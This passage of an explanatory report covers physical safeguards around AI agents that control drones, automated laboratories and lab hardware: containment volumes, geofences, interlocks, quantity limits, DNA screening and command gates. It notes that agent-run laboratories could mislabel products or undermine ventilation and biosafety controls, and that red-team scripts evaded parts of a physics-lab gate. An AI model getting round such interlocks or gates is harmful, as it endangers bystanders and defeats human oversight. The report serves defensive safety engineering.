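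It is unclear whether the term "self-evolving" covers today's agents. A manufacturer could argue that it does not, because a language model usually stays the same between updates. But the same model can write a new program for every request, so to a bystander the robot's behaviour changes each time. The regulation's purpose favours the broader reading, since a fixed risk assessment fails whether the model itself changes or only the programs it writes.

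An operator who connects an agent to a robot may also take on the manufacturer's duties, because the regulation assigns them to anyone who substantially modifies a machine. A software change can count as substantial if the original manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, requiring new guards or changes to the safety system. Connecting an agent to a robot that already stays within a guarded area would probably not meet that test. Giving an agent control of a robot that relied on a trained operator to keep it away from people might well meet it, because the robot would then need sensors or barriers to replace the operator's judgement.

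## Drones: keeping a machine inside an authorised volume

Because airspace cannot be fenced off, European aviation authorities authorise a drone to fly within a defined block of it, called the operational volume, and require the operator to work out where the drone could come down if it left that volume. The number of bystanders living there helps determine how reliable the drone must be.

The method is called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators, developed it and published version 2.5 as *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024). EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, then adapted it for Europe. SORA covers flights that are too risky for the general rules on small drones but do not need the full certification of a passenger aircraft.

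The European text of SORA, in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), sets a target of fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground. It defines a third party as someone who gains no economic benefit from the flight and has no control over its risk, which is close to the definition of a bystander who bears an externality. However, SORA counts only deaths and leaves privacy and damage to critical infrastructure to other assessments.

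### The zones around a flight

Suppose an operator surveys farmland with a four-rotor drone that is one metre wide and flies at up to 15 metres per second. The top of the operational volume is 120 metres above the ground.

| Zone | Size in this example | What must happen when the drone enters |
|---|---|---|
| Flight geography | Chosen by the operator | Nothing; this is normal flight |
| Contingency volume | 33.5 m on each side | The drone returns to the flight geography or lands safely |
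| Ground risk buffer | About 120 m beyond that | The flight ends immediately, and the drone comes down here |
| Adjacent ground area | Up to 5 km from the operational volume | The drone should never get here; if it does, the operator alerts the emergency services |

The operational volume consists of the flight geography and the contingency volume. EASA's standard values for the contingency volume allow 3 metres for satellite position error, 3 metres for imperfect position-holding and 1 metre for map error. A pilot reaction time of one second adds 15 metres, and stopping the drone by tilting it back at 45 degrees adds another 11.5 metres. A similar calculation gives a vertical margin of 23 metres, so the operator must plan to keep the drone below 97 metres rather than 120.

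The adjacent area extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at its maximum speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. This drone would cover only 2.7 kilometres in that time, so its adjacent area extends 5 kilometres.

### How wide the buffer must be

If the drone loses all power at 120 metres while moving at 15 metres per second, and we ignore drag and wind, it falls for

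*t* = √(2*h*/*g*) = √(2 × 120 / 9.81) ≈ 4.9 seconds

and travels 15 × 4.9 ≈ 74 metres before it hits the ground. EASA accepts this kind of calculation for helicopters and multirotor drones, with half the drone's width added. But it assumes that the motors stop exactly at the edge of the operational volume. If the system takes two seconds to end the flight, the drone covers another 30 metres first, for a total of 104 metres.

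A common rule of thumb makes the buffer as wide as the operational volume is high, which is 120 metres here. That covers the fall and the delay with 16 metres to spare. A third second of delay would use up nearly all of this margin. A tailwind of 5 metres per second would exceed it, raising the drone's ground speed to 20 metres per second and the total distance to about 139 metres. The rule doesn't depend on the drone's speed, so it suits slow drones better than fast ones. At the medium and high levels of containment, EASA requires the operator to consider wind and delays explicitly.

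A parachute softens the impact but can require a much wider buffer. If it takes two seconds to open and the drone then descends at 5 metres per second in a wind of 8 metres per second, the drone lands about 222 metres away. Fixed-wing drones can glide, so cutting the motors is only part of putting them in a safe state. In EASA's example, a drone that loses power at about 150 metres glides for almost 3 kilometres. If the system also sets the control surfaces so that the drone cannot glide, a buffer of 151 metres is enough.

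### Why the required strength depends on the neighbours

EASA sets three levels of robustness for containment, the measures that keep a drone within the operational volume and its buffer. Robustness combines how well a measure works with how strong the evidence is that it works.

| Requirement | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of leaving the operational volume, per flight hour | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |
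| Chance of leaving the buffer | No separate requirement | No single failure may cause it | No single failure may cause it |
| Evidence | The applicant's declaration | Tests, analysis or similar evidence | EASA verifies the design |

An applicant can meet the first requirement without calculating a probability by showing that no single failure of the relevant kind would take the drone out of the operational volume. At the low and medium levels, the relevant failures are those likely to occur at least once in a drone's life. The high level also includes failures that most drones of the type will never have. The low and medium levels allow the drone to leave the operational volume equally often, but the medium level adds a second barrier at the edge of the buffer. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Containment requirements* has the same structure.

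ARPAS-UK's *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025) sets out the assumptions behind the low level, which are that the drone leaves its operational volume once in 1,000 flight hours and that the termination system fails one time in ten. On those assumptions, a drone flies away about once in 10,000 flight hours.

The level an operator needs depends on the surroundings and on the flight's "specific assurance and integrity level", or SAIL, which runs from I to VI. A higher SAIL requires more evidence that the operator can keep control. Traficom, the Finnish regulator, wrote in guidance for an earlier version of SORA that operators should lose control less than once in 100 hours of SAIL II flight, and less than once in 10,000 hours of SAIL IV flight. The requirements below are for a drone up to three metres wide when the operator cannot assume that roofs will protect people.

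| Average density of the adjacent area (people per km²) | Largest outdoor crowd within 1 km | SAIL I–II | SAIL III | SAIL IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 500 | Below 40,000 | Low | Low | Low |
| Below 5,000 | Below 40,000 | Medium | Low | Low |
| Below 50,000 | 40,000 to 400,000 | High | Medium | Low |
| No upper limit | Above 400,000 | Not allowed under SORA | Not allowed under SORA | Medium |

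EASA assumes that a crash by a drone of this size endangers everyone in an area of about 65 square metres. At 5,000 people per square kilometre, that area contains 0.3 people on average, and at 50,000 it contains about three. To keep the expected number of deaths the same, the drone can reach the denser area only one-tenth as often. A drone with a higher SAIL can have weaker containment because it should lose control less often.

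The same flight can require different levels of containment on different dates. A SAIL II survey over quiet farmland may need only low containment, but it needs high containment on the weekend of a 50,000-person festival 800 metres away. EASA therefore requires a procedure for finding scheduled events nearby. If an agent can choose when to fly, the operator needs to repeat that check whenever the agent changes the date.

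### Geofences and flight termination

A geofence is software that compares a drone's position with a stored boundary and makes the drone stop, turn back or land. It can react faster than a pilot, but it works only if the measured position is correct. A drone that loses its satellite signal can often stay level and hold its height while the wind carries it sideways. In a wind of 8 metres per second, it would cross the 33.5-metre contingency volume in about four seconds. A well-designed system treats a lost position as an emergency and starts landing the drone within that time.

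A false position is harder to handle because it triggers no alarm. If a false signal like the one in Portland shifts the drone's reported position by 200 metres, the drone can cross the boundary while the geofence still registers it as well inside.

The second barrier is a flight termination system, which ends the flight by, for example, cutting the motors or releasing a parachute. It should work even if the flight computer has crashed, so it needs its own power supply and its own way to stop the motors. If it takes its position from the flight computer's receiver, one bad receiver disables both barriers. A second satellite receiver protects against a broken part but not against a false signal, which both receivers may accept. False satellite signals do not affect an observer who can see the drone and has a separate radio switch, though the switch still needs a working radio link.

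Termination systems can also trigger by mistake and drop the drone onto whatever is below, which is one reason SORA also counts the people under the operational volume. EASA treats an unplanned termination as a loss of control even if the drone never crosses a boundary.

For small areas, a tether avoids most of these problems because its length limits the drone's range whatever position the software reports. EASA accepts a tether at all three levels of robustness. The line and its attachments must withstand 1.5 times the greatest expected load, and the propellers must not be able to cut the line.

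### Limiting the injury instead

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) Part 107 rules generally keep small drones within the pilot's sight and away from people not involved in the flight. According to *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, by the US law firm Knobbe Martens, a 2021 amendment allowed some flights over people. The amendment created four categories, based mostly on how badly the drone could hurt someone.

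| Category | Main condition for flying over people |
|---|---|
| 1 | The drone weighs at most 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and has no exposed blades that could cut skin |
| 2 | An impact injures no more than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds (15 joules) |
| 3 | The same test with 25 foot-pounds (34 joules), and no flights over open-air crowds |
| 4 | The drone has an FAA airworthiness certificate |

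A one-kilogram weight dropped from about 1.5 metres lands with 15 joules of energy. A one-kilogram drone moving at 15 metres per second has about 112 joules of kinetic energy, but it may bend, break or glance off, so the person absorbs only part of that. The manufacturer has to show how severe the injury would be.

SORA assumes that most impacts are fatal and mainly limits how often a drone hits people, although it gives credit for parachutes and other ways to reduce the harm. The US categories instead limit the harm from each impact. An injury limit is useful for an agent-controlled drone because it still applies if the agent gets the address or the map wrong. But it rules out many larger drones and does little to protect a driver who swerves to avoid a drone on the road.

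The FAA has proposed a separate set of rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that qualified operators would no longer need a waiver for each case. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that the final version had been under federal review since 10 July and was still unpublished on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline. Harrison's *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (2026) noted in July that the rule's contents were not yet public.

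The August 2025 proposal would require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to give way to these drones in some circumstances, with exceptions near airports and over the most densely populated areas. Pilots who have nothing to do with the drone flight would then be partly responsible for avoiding a collision. The FAA reopened public comment on the provision in January 2026, and Ryan reports that a government audit later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance.

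### When an AI agent plans the route

An authorised volume suits an AI agent fairly well. EASA allows a flight geography large enough for routes that vary between flights, so an agent can replan inside it without a new authorisation. The geofence and the termination system enforce the same boundary whichever route the agent chooses.

The safety analysis is harder to apply to the agent. In its requirements for high containment, EASA defines a failure as an event that stops a component from working as intended, and says errors can cause failures but do not count as failures. If an agent confuses two addresses and plans a route across the boundary, every component may be working properly, so an engineer who looks only for broken parts could miss the mistake.

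The operator should therefore count the agent's mistakes separately. If its plans cross the boundary once in ten flight hours, the geofence must stop at least 99 of every 100 crossings to keep exits below one in 1,000 hours. At the medium and high levels, software whose development errors could directly take the drone beyond the buffer must follow a recognised engineering standard. It would be very hard to show that a language model meets such a standard, but it is realistic for a small geofence program that the agent cannot change.

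An agent's mistakes also undermine SORA's assumption that a drone flies away in a random direction. SORA uses the average population density of the adjacent area because of that assumption. A drone with the wrong delivery address flies towards a building where people probably live or work, so an operator using an agent should check the busiest places within range as well as the average density.

SORA also permits authorisations that are not tied to one location, if the operator has reliable procedures for drawing the volumes and buffers. An agent could draw them quickly, but it might draw a volume to fit the route it prefers, so a separate program should calculate the buffers from fixed formulas and an approved population map.

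SORA's limits apply per flight hour, so the total risk grows with the number of drones in a fleet. If an agent flies 100 drones at once and each flies away once in 10,000 hours, the fleet will have a fly-away about every 100 hours, or roughly every four days of continuous operation. One bad instruction could also send many drones the wrong way at the same time. EASA recommends that operators of simultaneous flights, such as light shows, look for faults that several drones share. Operators should also check for faults in any AI planner the drones have in common.

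Frequent model updates make test results less useful. Under EASA's guidance, 3,000 hours of representative flights without a loss of control can support a SAIL III operation, because they give 95% confidence that the loss-of-control rate is below one in 1,000 hours. If the operator replaces the model after 2,000 hours, the earlier flights may be weak evidence of how often the new one makes mistakes. Tests of the geofence and termination system remain valid for longer if the new model cannot alter either system and does not fly in conditions the tests left out.

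## Laboratory equipment: enclosures, interlocks and limits on experiments

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and automated equipment carries them out. Walls, ducts, filters and valves form most of the laboratory's physical boundary. Engineers designed them for human scientists, who usually know what is in the flask and can often see or smell when something goes wrong. An AI agent has only its instrument readings, and it may be working at night with nobody in the room.

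### What agents now do at the bench

AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, turns a typed request into a molecular biology experiment. The results appeared in Nature on 4 November, according to the China Science Daily article *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026).

*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes six agents that divide the work. Four plan procedures, search the literature, check reagent stocks and propose improvements, and the other two write and run the instrument code. In one trial, the agents had to improve an enzymatic method that builds DNA one letter at a time. They chose a washing solution and adjusted the reagents, and the yield per letter rose from 93% to 98%. When they shortened the reaction to save time, the yield fell slightly and they stopped.

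The largest demonstration stored data in DNA and read it back without errors. The 2025 run took 163 hours and 9,365 hardware steps, and the Nature version took 11,382 steps. According to EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026), people only maintained the equipment and restocked supplies. But Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, reports that they also built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, helped when equipment failed and interpreted some results.

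AutoDNA checks programs before running them, tracks the state of each instrument and schedules instrument use. In the 2025 version, language models did much of this checking. One detected that its program had left out a transfer step, so the instruments would have processed empty wells. Such checks are useful, but a model's check can fail for the same reasons as its plan. When a heater was busy, the agents moved an experiment to another device that could hold the same temperature. That did no harm, but devices that do the same job may have different ventilation or interlocks.

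*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's VERID framework, which keeps a running model of the laboratory, down to the volume of liquid in each well. Every program from the agent must succeed in a copy of that model before the robot may execute it. In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was 71.2 mm long, so the simulator rejected the move, and the agent mixed with seven tips instead.

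The new plan passed the simulation but caused a different error. Mixing coated the seven tips with concentrated dye, and each later delivered about 41% too much. The dry eighth tip worked correctly but looked faulty. The agent found the cause by repeating the test with the dry tip at the other end of the row. A simulator can detect only the problems its model includes, and this one did not model a film of dye inside a tip.

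People did less in each successive VERID case study. In the first, the agent noticed that its dilutions were wrong, and a person saw on video that this was because the tips were pressing against the bottom of the wells. In the second, a person only chose which limitations were worth overcoming. In the third, the agent had to identify unknown dye mixtures without supervision, using one plate and a fixed allowance of tips. A run that inherited notes from an earlier run had less than a fifth of the earlier run's error. All three studies used food colouring and water, so they could not test VERID's rules against dangerous combinations of reagents.

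Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues at the University of Toronto gave an agent narrower powers in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026). The agent proposed a set of small reactions for making a dye, chemists reviewed the design, and people prepared the 28 samples. The agent then chose the order in which an instrument measured the samples, interpreted the results and asked for repeats. Before it could start, a researcher had to approve the method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the permitted wells, and separately switch on the agent's access.

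Software enforced those limits. It refused or deferred 12 of 465 tool calls, including an injection the agent attempted before it had access and three repeats of an identical command. The agent worked for up to 8 hours 27 minutes without a message from a researcher. Its ranking of the reactions matched that of a conventional analysis of the same data.

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every sample to be measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface could not amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly to the database, bypassing the approval step. Nobody tested the emergency stop. The checks cover operations but not chemistry, so they would pass a hazardous reaction if the method was on the approved list and the instrument was free.

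The Toronto team later replayed the recorded data to the agent under different injection limits. With limits of eight or more, the agent always identified the best reaction, which it typically measured at about its seventh injection. A random order would take 14.5 injections on average. When the agent had enough injections for all 28 samples, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one only at the 21st. That was a single run, but it suggests that a tight limit on materials may do little harm to a laboratory's results.

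Other laboratories run too many experiments to review each one. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a system from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks that tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in two months, or about 600 a day. The system cut the cost of making a protein by about 40% from an earlier benchmark.

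### Five ways out of the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of an agent-run laboratory injuring anyone or releasing a hazardous material. Few such laboratories exist and most use tiny volumes, so the lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of how safe they would be with more dangerous work. Accidents in human-run laboratories and factories show more clearly how harm reaches bystanders.

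| Route | Main physical controls | How an agent could undermine them |
|---|---|---|
| Gas or vapour through ventilation | Fume hood, gas detector, automatic shut-off valve | Using a device that stands outside the hood |
| Fire through the building | Quantity limits, fire-resistant cabinets and walls | Placing many small orders that add up |
| Waste through drains | Holding tank, treatment before release | Producing waste that the treatment was not designed for |
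| Organisms on people or in the air | Filtered cabinet, inward airflow, biosafety level | Changing the organism or procedure after the risk assessment |
| Products in parcels | Identity tests, review before shipping | Mislabelling a sample |

A fume hood is a ventilated enclosure with a sliding window called a sash. Air flows in through the opening, commonly at about 0.5 metres per second, and carries vapour away from the room. If a robot arm needs the sash raised from 0.4 to 0.8 metres and the fan does not speed up, the air enters at half the speed and vapour escapes into the room more easily. A switch on the sash can prevent this by shutting off the gas supply whenever the opening is too large.

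A fume hood protects its user by sending the vapour outdoors, usually through a stack on the roof. The neighbours depend on the vapour being diluted and on the stack being well away from their windows and air intakes.

Biologists use a different enclosure, the biosafety cabinet, which passes air through a filter that catches at least 99.97% of particles, even at the size that is hardest to trap. The filter does not stop gases, and many cabinets return most of their air to the room. A fume hood usually has no such filter, so organisms released in it can leave through the exhaust stack. An agent that treats the two as interchangeable could therefore expose people in the room to gases or people in the neighbourhood to organisms.

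Biosafety levels combine cabinets with rules for the whole laboratory. They run from level 1, for organisms that rarely harm healthy adults, to level 4, for the most dangerous. At level 3, air must flow inwards from the corridor, so a leak tends to stay inside. The required level depends on the organism and the procedure, and an agent can change either one long before the safety committee next meets.

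People can carry an organism past all of this equipment. In 2004, researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, apparently from virus that colleagues believed they had killed. Nine people fell ill in the outbreak, and one researcher's mother died. Exhaust air caused a much larger outbreak in Lanzhou in 2019. A vaccine factory had used expired disinfectant, and the wind carried *Brucella* bacteria from its exhaust. More than 10,000 people tested positive.

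Liquid waste needs a holding tank because it can't be recovered once it enters a drain. Staff collect the liquid, treat it with heat or chemicals, confirm that the treatment worked and only then release it. An interlock can keep the outlet valve shut until a sensor has recorded the required temperature for the required time. Waste can also escape through leaking pipes. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England. Investigators concluded that it had probably leaked from old drains into the soil, and that vehicles had then carried it to a farm.

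Limits on the quantity of hazardous material reduce the possible harm even when every other control fails. The model building code behind most US state rules lets a laboratory area on the seventh floor hold only 5% of the hazardous material allowed at ground level, partly because fire crews take longer to reach it. In Toronto, the 28 samples together contained at most 2.8 mL of acetonitrile, a flammable and toxic solvent. If all of it evaporated into a closed 50-cubic-metre room, the air would contain about 26 parts per million (ppm), below the US workplace limit of 40. But instruments of that type often draw solvent from litre bottles, and a litre evaporating in the same room would produce more than 9,000 ppm, so the limit has to cover everything in the room and not just the experiment.

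A limit that exists only in words is easy to exceed. In 2010, two graduate students at Texas Tech University made about 10 grams of an explosive compound, although their supervisors had verbally set a limit of 100 milligrams. The compound exploded, and one student lost three fingers. An agent that receives its limit in a prompt can exceed it in much the same way. A dispenser that physically holds no more than 100 milligrams protects people from both a student's mistake and an agent's.

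Products leave a laboratory's enclosures when they are shipped, and the recipient relies on the label. In 2015 the US Defense Department discovered that one of its laboratories in Utah had for years sent live anthrax to dozens of other laboratories as dead samples. Agents could also mislabel products. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* notes that a 2023 paper reported that A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, had made dozens of new materials, and that Nature later corrected the paper after outside researchers raised questions. That was a scientific problem, not a safety one, but a laboratory that can be wrong about what it has made should have its products independently tested before it ships them.

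### A carbon monoxide leak, worked through

Carbon monoxide is a useful gas for some syntheses, and it is toxic and has no smell. Suppose an agent runs a reaction that uses it, and a fitting leaks 10 mL a minute into the room. Once the concentration has settled,

steady concentration = release rate / ventilation rate

Ten millilitres is 0.00001 cubic metres. If the ventilation removes 10 cubic metres of air a minute, the concentration is 1 part per million (ppm). If a fan belt breaks and only 0.1 cubic metres a minute leaves the room, the concentration is 100 ppm.

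| Official limit for carbon monoxide | Concentration |
|---|---|
| US outdoor air standard, averaged over 8 hours | 9 ppm |
| UK workplace limit, averaged over 8 hours | 20 ppm |
| US recommended workplace limit, averaged over a working day | 35 ppm |
| US legal workplace limit, averaged over 8 hours | 50 ppm |
| UK workplace limit, averaged over 15 minutes | 100 ppm |

The same leak is well below every limit with the fan running and far above most of them without it. The outdoor standard is the fairest guide for bystanders, because workplace limits are set for healthy adults who go home after a shift. A neighbour may be a baby or a heart patient and may breathe the air all night.

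The concentration takes time to build up. In a room of volume *V*, with a leak *G* and ventilation *Q*, it follows

*C*(*t*) = (*G*/*Q*)(1 − e^(−*Qt*/*V*))

In a 50-cubic-metre room at full ventilation, the concentration from the leak approaches 1 ppm within about 15 minutes. With the fan broken, it reaches 11 ppm after an hour and 62 ppm after eight. The agent in Toronto once worked for 8 hours 27 minutes without hearing from a researcher. If the fan failed and the leak began at the start of such a gap, the next person to enter the room would be exposed to about 64 ppm.

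Nothing in the agent's plan would look wrong, because the leak and the broken belt are not part of it. With the fan working, a bad plan would have to release a litre of gas a minute to do the same damage. A sensor in the duct therefore improves safety here much more than a careful review of the plan.

An airflow interlock connects that sensor to a valve on the gas supply. A spring holds the valve closed, and it opens only while the sensor measures enough air. The sensor has to measure the airflow itself, since the fan's motor can keep turning after its belt breaks or its filter clogs. Adding a flow restrictor, a narrow passage that limits how fast gas can leave the cylinder, lets the engineer set a worst case in advance:

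largest permitted leak = concentration limit × lowest permitted airflow

If the valve closes whenever airflow drops below 5 cubic metres a minute and the limit is 9 ppm, the restrictor may pass at most 45 mL of gas a minute. The average concentration in the room then stays below the outdoor standard, whatever the agent orders.

The calculation assumes that air mixes evenly, but someone standing beside the fitting would breathe a higher concentration of gas than the room average. The interlock also cannot stop leaks upstream of the valve, so the valve should be mounted on the cylinder and the cylinder kept in a ventilated cabinet. To reduce some of the remaining risk, a separate gas detector should close the valve and warn people to stay out, because gas already in an unventilated room takes hours to clear. The cylinder can also be very small. One litre of carbon monoxide, measured at room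 pressure, gives at most 20 ppm in this room even if all of it escapes and the ventilation fails completely.

### Safe-SDL, step by step

Most interlocks act on one condition, such as low airflow. *Safe-SDL* (Zhang, Que and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that would enforce many conditions at once. The proposal starts from the problem that a language model can write a command that is valid code but chemically dangerous, which the paper calls the "syntax-to-safety gap".

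The proposal first defines an operational design domain, the set of conditions under which the laboratory may run. Engineers write each condition as a mathematical constraint on measurable quantities such as temperature, pressure, stock levels and the position of a robot arm. The laboratory is inside the domain only while it satisfies every constraint.

A control barrier function then keeps it inside. The idea is to measure the remaining safety margin and restrict how fast it may shrink. For a heater with a maximum of 80°C, the margin is *h* = 80 − *T*, and a simple version of the rule is

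rate of heating ≤ *γh*

With *γ* set to 0.1 per minute, the sample may warm by up to 2°C a minute at 60°C, but only 0.2°C a minute at 78°C. If the agent requests 5°C a minute at 60°C, the controller reduces the rate to 2°C a minute. The controller changes a command only if it breaks the rule, and then by the smallest amount that satisfies the rule.

This works only if the controller has enough power over the equipment, which *Safe-SDL* states as an assumption. A controller that can only turn down a heater cannot stop a reaction that produces its own heat. It would also need a way to cool the reaction and a temperature sensor that is still in the flask.

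The last component, a protocol named CRUTD, handles each command as a transaction, in the way a bank's database handles a payment. The steps are:

1. Create: the agent submits its request.
2. Read: the system reserves the equipment and records its current state.
3. Undergo: a simulation carries out the request.
4. Test: the system compares the simulated result with the safety constraints.
5. Do: the equipment performs the action while sensors monitor it.
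6. Confirm: the system checks that the real result matches the expected one.

If any step fails, the system aborts the transaction, rolls back and logs the event. But a laboratory cannot unmix two liquids, so once the fifth step has begun, the system can only "roll back" by moving to a safe state, which somebody has to choose beforehand for each procedure.

*Safe-SDL* proposes much more than it tests. It finds some of the same principles in two existing laboratory control systems, UniLabOS and Osprey. Its evaluation concerns language models, which showed serious failures on LabSafety Bench, a set of questions about laboratory safety. Those failures are a good argument for limits outside the model, but the evaluation does not measure how many accidents these particular limits would prevent. VERID's simulation step resembles the third and fourth steps of CRUTD, and its refusal of the eight-tip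 move is evidence that the idea can work for geometry and volumes.

### Whether models notice laboratory hazards

A hazard that nobody has written down as a constraint may still be visible on the bench. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can spot such hazards. Cameras on a robot's head, torso and wrists recorded 164 tasks at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink. The tasks range from harmless ones to ones a robot should refuse outright. Models answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions about the scenes. In a second test, they had to identify the hazards and write a safe plan in their own words.

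The benchmark covers 20 proprietary models, 9 open-source ones and 3 designed for robots. The table gives some of the better results, in percent.

| | Multiple-choice questions | Safety score in the open test | Plans that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 92.0 | 87.3 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 50.0 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 42.1 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 73.2 | 51.2 | 41.5 |
| GPT-o3 | 78.5 | 48.5 | 40.2 |

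The models' performance fell by an average of 32.0% between the multiple-choice questions and the open test, while the human score fell by less than five points. GPT-o3 did best of these four models on the multiple-choice questions and worst on the open test, so multiple-choice scores are a poor way to choose a model for a laboratory. On the two most dangerous classes of task, where the robot should stop or refuse, people were right 94.5% of the time and Gemini-3-Pro 77.1%.

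Sun and colleagues found that performance depended largely on whether a model detected the unsafe objects and conditions. Transparent glassware and liquid surfaces are hard to see on camera. A laboratory can avoid part of this problem by giving the agent data from barcodes, weight sensors and level sensors instead of relying on camera images.

No robot acted on the plans, so the test does not show whether a bad answer would have caused an accident or whether the robot could have carried out a good one. The models tested are also older than the ones now in use. VERID ran on a preview of Gemini 4 Argon and the Toronto agent's replay on Claude Opus 5, and no LABSHIELD scores for either appear to be public. Newer models have probably closed some of the gap, but they would have to close nearly all of it before an operator could treat a model's view of the bench as a safety control.

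### Safe for the room, dangerous in the product

Every control described so far protects people from the experiment while it runs. Turner objects that operational safety is not the same as biosecurity, which means preventing the misuse of biological materials and knowledge. A laboratory with safe airflow and drains, and an agent that never exceeds a limit, could still make something that harms people after it leaves the building. The Toronto checks would not detect this, because they test whether an action is authorised and the instrument is available. VERID's simulation would not detect it either, because it tracks volumes and positions.

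How urgent this is depends on what agents can do. AutoDNA's demonstrations involved only nucleic acids, not cells or animals, and Turner notes that the paper does not show novices could carry out dangerous work. The DNA strands in the 2025 storage test were eight letters long, far too short to encode anything harmful. At the reported yield of 97.7% per letter, about 83% of eight-letter strands come out complete, but only about 10% of 100-letter strands would.

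*From capability uplift to capability governance* (2026), a review of AI and biosecurity, predicts, however, that future agents could reduce the expertise such work requires. It suggests that the added capability may come more from coordinating many tools than from any one model. AutoDNA is a fairly direct example of such coordination. According to Turner, the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks has questioned whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight.

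Many companies that make DNA already compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check that the customer is a real institution with a plausible reason to order it. The sequence check works the same way whether a person or an agent places the order. The customer check needs more care, because an agent can place orders through an account that looks like a normal laboratory's. Suppliers could require a named person to take responsibility for each unusual order.

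AutoDNA makes its own DNA, so no supplier can screen the sequence. The screening then has to happen in the laboratory, through an interlock that the agent cannot bypass and that keeps the synthesis machine from running until a screening service approves the sequence. Delley and colleagues propose something similar, in which VERID would detect plans that involve making DNA or RNA, trace how materials combine from step to step, and send the sequences to a service such as SecureDNA. Comparison with known organisms may miss a sequence that an AI model has designed from scratch, so they also want screening that predicts what a sequence does. Their experiments did not include any of this.

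For chemistry, Liu and colleagues suggest adding a separate safety agent to assess the hazards of a campaign before a researcher approves it. The agent could catch mistakes that a busy chemist misses. But this would still be one model checking another, so the agent should be able to block a campaign but never to approve one alone.

Remote laboratories, which run experiments for outside customers, have to apply the same checks to the people and agents that send them work. They can also limit what they keep in the building. An agent cannot grow an organism that the laboratory does not have, even if it has misled every piece of software involved. But a laboratory that stocks only harmless strains cannot study dangerous ones, which some laboratories need to do.

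Critics of stricter screening worry about delays and false alarms, which fall mostly on honest researchers. This concern applies more to screening measurements than to screening products. Nobody can review 600 reaction mixtures a day in any depth. But a laboratory usually ships far fewer products than it makes measurements, so a qualified person who did not approve the experiments can check what each product is and who will receive it.

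## Checks between the agent and the hardware

An agent reaches radios, robots and laboratory instruments alike by sending commands through software. A command gate is a check on that route that can refuse or limit commands and that the agent cannot alter. It compares each command with fixed limits and with measurements of the equipment's current state, and the comparison has four possible results.

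| Result | Radio | Robot | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | A one-milliwatt signal into a cable | A slow move with nobody nearby | Heating an approved solvent to 40°C |
| Reduce | 100 milliwatts requested, 1 sent | 1 m/s requested near a person, 0.5 allowed | Heating at 5°C a minute cut to 2°C |
| Hold for approval | First use of an antenna | Entering a room that is not on the map | A reagent that is not on the list |
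| Refuse | Any signal on a GPS frequency | A move beyond a joint's range | Opening a gas valve with the fan off |

Reducing a command can change what it achieves. For example, half a dose of the chemical that stops a reaction may not stop it. *PhyAgentOS* (2026) describes a robot gate that adjusts a command only where someone has explicitly authorised that kind of adjustment, and otherwise rejects the command or substitutes a safe halt. The gate also rejects values that are not valid numbers. In most programming languages, a "greater than" comparison between "not a number" and a limit returns false, so a simple speed check would let the value through.

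### A gate in a physics laboratory

*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for experiments at Duke University that hold single charged atoms in an electric trap. The gate screens each control script the agent writes for forbidden instructions, runs it in a simulation and compares every simulated operation with the limits for that device. If every operation is within its limits, the gate issues a token that works once and only for that exact script. If an operation exceeds a limit, the gate blocks the script. If the script uses a device that has no limits set, the gate refers it to a person.

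The team attacked its own gate with 1,932 scripts. The gate rejected every direct attempt to exceed a configured limit, including those that built up a value in a loop, and it approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts. But the screening step missed some forbidden instructions written in an unusual form, and the simulation did not reproduce every feature of every device.

The simulation also follows only one path through a script, because it assumes the light detector always counts zero photons. A script that takes ten yes-or-no measurements and acts on each has 1,024 possible paths. The gate is meant to reject such scripts but can miss disguised ones.

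The oxygen supply and the oven that produces the atoms get stronger protection. The gate refuses any script that operates the supply, and the oven is not connected to the agent. All these limits protect the apparatus, so an operator would have to work out further limits, based on how far away the neighbours are, to protect them.

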